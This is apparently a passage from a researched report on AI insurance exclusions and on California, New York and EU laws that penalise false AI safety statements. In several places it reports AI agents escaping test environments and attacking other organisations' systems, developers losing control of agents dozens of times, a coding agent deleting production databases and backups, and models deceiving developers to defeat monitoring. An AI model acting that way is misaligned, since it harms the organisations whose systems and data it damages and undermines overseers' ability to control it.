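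Charging for the average loss is safe only if the losses are mostly independent, meaning that one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. The standard deviation of the insurer's yearly total is

L × √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

where L is the size of a loss, n the number of customers, p the yearly chance of a loss and ρ the correlation between any two customers' losses.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the yearly total |
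|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million |
| 1 (all fail together) | $1 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the total ten times as variable. Adding customers doesn't solve this if they all use the same model. In the last row, the model fails for everyone at once in one year in a hundred, and the insurer owes $10 billion after collecting $130 million in premiums.

Thousands of businesses depend on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. They could not absorb 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues,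 2026) applied six standard tests of insurability to AI risks. The risk of a chatbot giving false answers passed all six, but the risk of a widely shared model failing did not pass the tests for independence, a limited maximum loss and an affordable premium.

Insurers also find it hard to estimate how often AI will cause losses and how large those losses will be. Motor insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but AI has produced few insurance claims so far, and last year's may involve a model no longer on sale. Insurers therefore rely more on tests and on what the developer tells them, so a false safety claim affects the premium more.

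### What the exclusions remove

Verisk, through its Insurance Services Office, writes standard wording that much of the US market uses. Its three optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a competitor. Insurance Journal describes them as follows:

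| Form | Cover it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. If a chatbot developer were sued over a user's death, CG 40 47 could remove cover for the lawsuit, while CG 40 48 would leave it in place.

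Verisk's exclusion forms apply to any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents. They exclude any otherwise covered injury "arising out of" such a system, which courts could read broadly. For example, a builder who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

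Insurers have quickly filed these exclusions with state regulators. Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level records by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, with 2,369 in force. But an insurer can leave an exclusion out of a customer's policy even when the form is in force. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may use only for risky customers. Liberty Mutual and AXA made almost 28% of the generative AI filings. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which a developer facing a very large claim would need most because they pay after its main policy runs out.

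AIG and Chubb can use Verisk's forms, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. AIG said it adopts standard forms automatically, and had told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" AI exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as limited.

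The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, and for claims about the policyholder's own AI procedures. Leung and colleagues classed 39 of 55 AI threats as excluded under Berkley's wording, compared with three under a strict reading of Verisk's.

Berkley's wording would also leave a developer that makes false safety claims with less cover than Verisk's would. Berkley designed it for three kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers investor suits. Verisk's general liability forms hardly affect those suits, because investors who lose money on a false claim have suffered no bodily injury or property damage. But a D&O policy that excludes AI development would be of little use to a company whose business is almost entirely AI development.

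Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposed the exclusions in an October 2026 letter to leading insurers. It accepted that AI agents create some new risks, but Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, called excluding AI risks a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. Its objection is unsurprising because it negotiates for buyers, but its advice to clients gives insurers a commercial reason not to impose exclusions.

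### Silent AI cover

Most insurance for AI losses is silent, meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Aon estimates that silent policies account for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, gave the same figure in a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry called AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

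Silent cover can be valuable to the business that has it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Courts also tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

However, insurers have mostly not charged for the AI risk in silent cover. If a premium takes no account of AI, a developer with careful safety tests pays the same as one that never ran any. Silent cover therefore gives a developer no financial reason to make its safety claims true, and may reduce what it pays if they prove false.

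Insurers went through something similar with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required insurers to say whether certain property policies covered such attacks. Businesses that lost cover under general liability policies could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that contractors have no equivalent for AI. The review of state filings found no regulator-approved AI policy to replace the cover that the new exclusions remove.

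A company can also lose silent cover without noticing. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers may narrow a definition or change an application question without adding a conspicuous exclusion. The same AI failure may fall under different policies depending on how the victim words the lawsuit. If each insurer narrows its policy separately, a claim can end up with no cover.

### What a developer can buy

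Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. It has sold this kind of insurance since 2018, mainly to back performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. AIUC also offers up to $50 million, and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Armilla, another specialist, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026.

Insurers often base these policies on simulations that estimate how frequently a model makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit of the product. Testudo, a British specialist, promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits" when it began selling cover in January 2026. It insured businesses that use other companies' models, but not companies that develop generative AI or sell it as a service, so it had less opportunity to check a developer's claims directly.

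The wording of these policies can make them less useful than their limits suggest. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, which makes them poorly suited to a developer that releases a new model every few months. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain. Anthropic admits that developers cannot fully control what a model does, so an insurer might argue that this exclusion applies to every large language model.

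OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report. That would pay for only one verdict the size of Tesla's $243 million Miami verdict. OpenAI was considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for losses. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»* reports that it had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-related liabilities.

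Anthropic was already using its own resources to help fund the $1.5 billion book settlement. That case was about copyright, not safety, but it shows the size of bill a developer can face:

| Cover | Amount | Share of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla's limit | $25 million | 1.7% |
| Munich Re's or AIUC's limit | $50 million | 3.3% |
| OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 | $300 million | 20% |

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms "or at all", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says the biggest developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in describing a shortage.

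Trout found that the largest insurance policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars, and that a company can combine several policies to reach perhaps $20 billion. The shortage of AI cover is therefore probably due more to poor data and correlated losses than to a lack of money in the insurance industry. It may ease as claims accumulate, provided that new models are similar enough to earlier ones for the old claims to be informative.

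A developer with more than $100 billion in cash has little financial need for a $50 million policy. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell such policies partly as a way to reassure regulators and investors that an outsider has examined the risk. Unlike a paid auditor, the insurer has money at risk, but the amount is small for Munich Re, and a start-up insurer that needs customers may accept a bad risk.

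### Cyber policies after the agent incidents

Insurers were more willing to keep covering AI under cyber policies. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers, Beazley, QBE and MSIG reviewed how their policies described an attack. They were mostly clarifying how existing cover applied rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE said its cyber policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

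Many policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The agent was using valid credentials with too many permissions, so a policy that pays for unauthorised access might not cover the loss. Some cyber policies also cap AI losses well below the main limit, so $5 million of cover might include only $500,000 for AI.

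A victim like Hugging Face is in a stronger position. Typical cyber policies pay for unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026). The developer's own cyber policy will not automatically pay for damage the developer's agent does to someone else. Its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally pays only if someone alleges that the developer did something wrong, such as failing to contain the agent. If an insurer pays the victim, it can usually sue the developer in the victim's place, so the developer may still bear the cost.

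Insurers and policyholders may also disagree about how many events took place. Suppose an agent makes 100 intrusions into one company, each causing $200,000 of damage. The company's policy pays up to $10 million per event after a deductible of $250,000. If the intrusions count as one event, the damage totals $20 million and the insurer pays the full $10 million. If they count as 100 events, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

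Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses from a single model's failure that affects many organisations at once, because underwriters fear such correlated losses most. Another concerns losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event.

### Cancelling a policy over a false answer

Exclusions apply whether or not a developer was honest, but rescission, which cancels a policy from its start, applies only if the buyer misstated a material fact. Travelers used rescission against International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack in May 2022.

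ICS had answered on its application that it required multi-factor authentication for "administrative or privileged access", meaning that a password alone was not enough to log in to the most powerful accounts. After the attack, Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had not been using multi-factor authentication to protect its servers, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Travelers said it would not have sold the policy if it had known.

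Travelers denied the claim and, on 6 July, asked a federal court to declare the $1 million policy void (Reed Smith, 2022). On 26 August, ICS agreed to let the court cancel the policy. Insurance Journal reported that the agreement removed cover for all past, present and future claims, not just the one for the attack.

That took about seven weeks, far less than a typical investor lawsuit. A false answer on an application form is also harder to defend as puffery, because a yes-or-no answer about a specific control is either right or wrong. In many US states, the insurer doesn't have to show that the false answer was deliberate. But the case is a weak legal precedent, because ICS gave in before the court ruled. Taft's lawyers had thought Travelers might struggle to prove its case.

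Travelers also discovered the problem only after the attack. An insurer that checks a customer's answers only after a large claim does nothing to make that customer safer before then, although the threat of rescission may make other applicants more careful.

Insurers now ask AI companies for records of bias tests, evaluation results and model cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains how insurers can use a company's answers as grounds for refusing a claim. If an insurer asks whether a developer monitors its AI agents, a risk manager who knows that staff review the coding agents' records could honestly answer yes, without realising that nobody checks the agents in tests run by contractors. In August, Anthropic acknowledged a similar gap in its monitoring.

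Halbreich advises companies to negotiate terms under which a misstatement counts against them only if it was knowing and material, and never allows the insurer to cancel the whole policy. A risk manager can also confirm that a safety procedure exists without promising that staff follow it. That would be sensible for the company, but the insurer would learn much less from it. For example, OpenAI had monitoring tools before the Hugging Face breach, but its staff underestimated one of the alerts.

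The cases in the earlier sections include no report of an AI developer losing cover or paying a higher premium because of a specific false safety claim. Insurers may have penalised developers for such claims without it becoming public, since premiums and renewal talks are usually private and a developer that lost its cover would have little reason to announce it. Insurance Journal reported that no leading court case had yet addressed how to interpret AI exclusions.

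### When D&O insurers can refuse to pay

Insurers are most likely to face losses from a false safety claim through directors and officers (D&O) cover, because investors often sue executives over what they said. D&O policies normally exclude deliberate dishonesty. Leung and colleagues found no product publicly advertised as covering AI washing, and they warn buyers not to expect D&O insurance to pay for knowing or reckless misstatements.

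To win a fraud suit, investors have to show scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), but the same evidence may help the insurer refuse to pay. Investors and executives therefore both have a reason to settle before a verdict. The fraud exclusion may lead to a settlement more often than it makes executives pay with their own money.

An insurer could also refuse to pay a claim because the policyholder gave a false answer in the application. Policyholders often negotiate a clause that removes cover only from executives who knew about the misstatement. This penalizes those executives, whereas a fine or a fall in the share price mostly costs shareholders.

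The venture capitalist David Sacks, who belongs to a White House AI task force, has suggested that D&O insurance could strengthen the voluntary safety agreement that developers signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, he wrote, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover. An executive who might be personally liable would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage written reports. Insurers could reduce this risk by denying cover only to executives who ignored a report.

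Mergers can leave gaps in insurance coverage even when nobody lied. Halbreich describes claims that involve conduct both before and after a takeover. The acquired company's policy may exclude these claims because some of the conduct came after the takeover, and the buyer's policy may exclude them because some came before. Lawsuits over Grok's images could raise this issue because they concern events before and after SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Whether SpaceX has such a gap depends on the wording of its policies.

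### Whether insurers can regulate developers

The case for insurers as private regulators is that their own money is at stake. Lior (2022) considers this role for AI in *Insuring AI*, and Trout lists ways insurers have filled it elsewhere, including enforcing safety codes, auditing customers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter laws. Insurers can also update premiums every year, while a legislature may take several years to change a rule.

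Insurance can also increase harm, because a company that expects someone else to pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout says insurers reduce harm only when their checks and incentives outweigh it. Critics point to cases where insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

Price incentives are unlikely to have much effect on the largest developers. Suppose an insurer charges 3% of the limit for a $50 million policy, or $1.5 million a year, and offers a 20% discount for good safety evidence. The discount would save $300,000 a year, which Anthropic earned in a little over two minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a vendor with annual revenue of $50 million, the saving would be 0.6% of revenue. A small vendor may also need insurance to win business customers, so losing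 its cover could cost it far more than the discount is worth.

Insurers are therefore better placed to check companies like Workado than companies like OpenAI. An underwriter could have tested Workado's detector as easily as any buyer could. Checking whether a frontier developer can contain its agents requires access to internal systems, and a developer that can pay its own losses may refuse to grant it.

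The evidence that insurers are withdrawing is also more mixed than the number of exclusions suggests. Leung and colleagues looked at 461 combinations of an AI threat and an insurance product for which they could identify a position. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in about 53% of these, were unclear in 27% and excluded it in 20%. But the study accepted insurers' marketing claims, and Leung and colleagues expect the actual policies to cover less. Insurers seem to be staying in cyber insurance while narrowing D&O and general liability cover, which matter more for lawsuits over false safety claims.

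When insurers withdraw coverage, the developer pays the whole penalty. The same is true when it uses a captive insurer, because it owns the insurer. But neither arrangement brings in an outsider to check the developer's safety claims before someone gets hurt.

Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes, where developers' own incentives are weakest. Yet existing policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout proposes requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers would not be allowed to rely solely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit from greater demand for AI insurance, but says the company did not fund the research.

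In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so each would have a reason to question the others' safety claims. Developers would have to show the insurer evidence they now keep secret. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because it could help competitors, so a mutual would probably need independent staff who could inspect such material without passing it on. A handful of members would also be far too few for their losses to average out.

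*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies could have limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards. For catastrophes, it suggests combining a developers' mutual with government support. AIUC's July report estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. That is five times the most commercial cover that Trout thinks one company can get. Governments or victims would bear any losses that the developer and its insurers could not pay.

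## California, New York and the EU: laws that punish false safety statements

California's SB 53, the first US state law of its kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids AI developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under these laws by early December, and California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November.

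### How a published framework becomes a duty

SB 53 covers frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish:

- a framework describing how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally
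- a report on each new frontier model, no later than its release, that summarises the risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days

It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

The developer decides most of what the framework contains but then has to comply with it, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable for as long as it stays in the document. The developer can withdraw the promise by publishing the new version and giving a reason. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause training would therefore not have broken SB 53 in itself. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a precise commitment is easier to break.

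SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The claims about Autopilot, Evolv's scanners, ChatGPT's safety for teenagers and Grok's images would almost certainly fall outside this definition.

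### Which statements the law forbids

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the first rule faces no fine under SB 53.

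A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably protect a developer that tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge with the best available method, reported that it found none, and later learned that the method was flawed. If a developer sincerely believed its model was harmless but had run no test, its statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable.

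SB 53's standard falls between those for investor suits and FTC cases. The state does not have to prove scienter, but a developer's honest and reasonable belief in its statement is a defence.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees who work on the most serious risks can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a violation. The law gives investors no right to sue and doesn't count a fall in the share price as property damage. Investors may still benefit indirectly, because a published framework contains factual statements that a court is less likely to dismiss as puffery.

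Investors will learn less from the law's incident reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state exempts these reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so shareholders may not hear about a serious failure even if the developer reports it on time.

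### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

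The Midas Project reads OpenAI's framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says it needs them only when that risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

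Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needs evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

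The good-faith exemption may help OpenAI less than it seems, because it applies only to statements, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. An honest misreading could excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied, but it would not excuse the missing safeguards if a court adopted the Midas Project's interpretation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. If they read safety frameworks the same way, vague drafting would protect developers less.

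If OpenAI's clarification actually changed the framework, the company had to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. A developer that could reinterpret its framework in each model's safety report would never have to acknowledge a change.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would enforce the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No case over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The possible penalty is unclear because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. One release without the safeguards might be a single violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If a court counted each day as a violation, the penalty for 60 days could reach $60 million.

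Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the agents that had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

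According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

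OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major developer had found. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California's two claims rest on its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Neither rests on SB 53, even though that law seems written for a developer that made safety assurances and ignored its own policies.

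One likely reason is that the breach fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, a point that The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* attributes to Politico. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It is also a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

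This gap was partly deliberate. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that limited some types of incident to cases of actual harm, added the good-faith exemption, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack.

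In August, OpenAI also proposed toughening SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or testing, and by making developers monitor those models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first attempt at an AI safety law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The proposal would help the public, but it would also subject OpenAI's rivals to rules that OpenAI was already changing its own practices to meet.

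The older laws also do not require California to connect OpenAI's assurances to a catastrophe, and SB 53's good-faith exemption does not apply to them. Under these laws, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged violations, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. California can still use the older laws because SB 53's duties add to those under other laws.

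The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as the violations, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted misleading messages that reached 100,000 people, the maximum would be $500 million. California courts have accepted the second approach. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, calculated at $1,250 per deceptive communication.

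Bonta sued about four months after the attack and less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena described in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which is fast for a regulator. But he alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents, so the state may face a long dispute over evidence before it can prove what OpenAI knew when it gave its assurances.

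### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows SB 53's approach but sets a shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. The New York terms below come from Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 signing announcement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
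| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish safety protocols |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's Department of Financial Services will also have an office that assesses large developers and publishes yearly reports. With continuing responsibility for developers, the office may notice a misleading framework sooner than a prosecutor who waits for tips. But the higher penalty changes little for the biggest companies, since Anthropic earned $3 million in about 23 minutes in the third quarter.

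Illinois has passed a similar law. The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's and reports that OpenAI backed them. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. A federal law could instead replace the state laws with weaker rules, and the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

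### The EU's larger fines

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
- require a developer to reduce a serious risk
- restrict a model's sale in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall

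Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing a request or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission only has to show negligence, so a developer that carelessly gave it a false account of its monitoring could be liable even if the developer believed the account.

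The EU act's rule on misleading information covers what a developer tells regulators, while SB 53 covers what it tells the public. A false claim about containment on a developer's website might violate SB 53 but would not by itself violate the EU rule. If the developer repeated the claim in reply to a formal request from the Commission, it could face the much larger EU fine.

The EU also covers more models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra safety duties on those models' developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such differences in definition and scope may seem small but have often held up legislation. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

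Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year. The table compares the maximum penalties with its third-quarter sales:

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic took to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| SB 53 before the amendments, one violation | $10 million | 78 minutes |
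| EU AI Act, 3% of nine months' revenue | $1 billion | 5.4 days |

The EU maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so the maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would be based on all of 2026. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched its third-quarter revenue, that maximum would be about $1.5 billion. Delay normally makes a penalty less of a deterrent, but it also raises the maximum for a developer growing this fast.

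Suppose skipping a promised safety test saves a developer $20 million. A single $1 million state penalty would not deter the developer even if the state were certain to detect the violation. A $1 billion EU fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above 2%. However, fines near the maximum are rare, and the developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

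Violating SB 53 could cost a developer more than the $1 million limit on penalties. If a court found that the developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk, investors could use the finding in their own lawsuits, and insurers could check whether the developer had made the same claim when applying for coverage.

### Who checks the claims

A larger penalty does little if nobody discovers the false statement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, although they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

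According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the law. In 2026, it passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September.

According to Mondaq, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from checking AI companies' compliance with California law from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the system at the client company in the past year. Their reports must say whether the company followed its internal safety standards, which is the central question under SB 53. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

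SB 813 also gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, because having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm caused by an AI model. But developers who expect a bad result can decline. Investors and insurers could partly correct for this by treating the lack of an audit as a warning sign, and Mondaq already advises investors to ask about audits before buying into a company.

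Newsom signed an order on 18 September that moved up some deadlines for the auditor laws. In it, he also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on stationing auditors inside frontier developers, having them verify safety frameworks, and adding loss of control to the incidents that developers must report. Requiring verification would address ARI's objection more directly than either September law does.

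*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable to SB 53. It argues that because companies hold much of the expertise needed to manage AI risks, the state should let them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies should then verify. The report calls the law a critical first step, but says California needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

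Regulators can penalise a safety claim only after someone shows that it is unsupported. METR's review of Anthropic showed that an outside evaluator with internal data can find a misleading impression that the public could not, but Anthropic had agreed to that review. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that Bonta plans a programme to build AI expertise in his office. Until the state can check frameworks routinely, SB 53 will work best against developers whose own documents or staff reveal the problem.

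### A withdrawal that needed no false statement

The US government moved much faster in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Export controls let the department restrict technology on grounds of national security or foreign policy, so it did not have to show that Anthropic had misled anyone.

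Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the two models accounted for a tenth of that, 19 days without them would have cost about $170 million in sales, or 170 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The loss could be much smaller if customers switched to older Claude models. But as with Cruise's permits, the government could stop the product before the company could contest the decision.

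Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such interventions amount to licensing in practice, even though the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The power to order a dangerous model withdrawn can protect the public, but it gives developers another reason to play down alarming test results. Penalties for misleading statements can counteract that temptation only if they cost the developer more than a withdrawal would. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, which is unlikely to exceed the cost of withdrawing a leading model.
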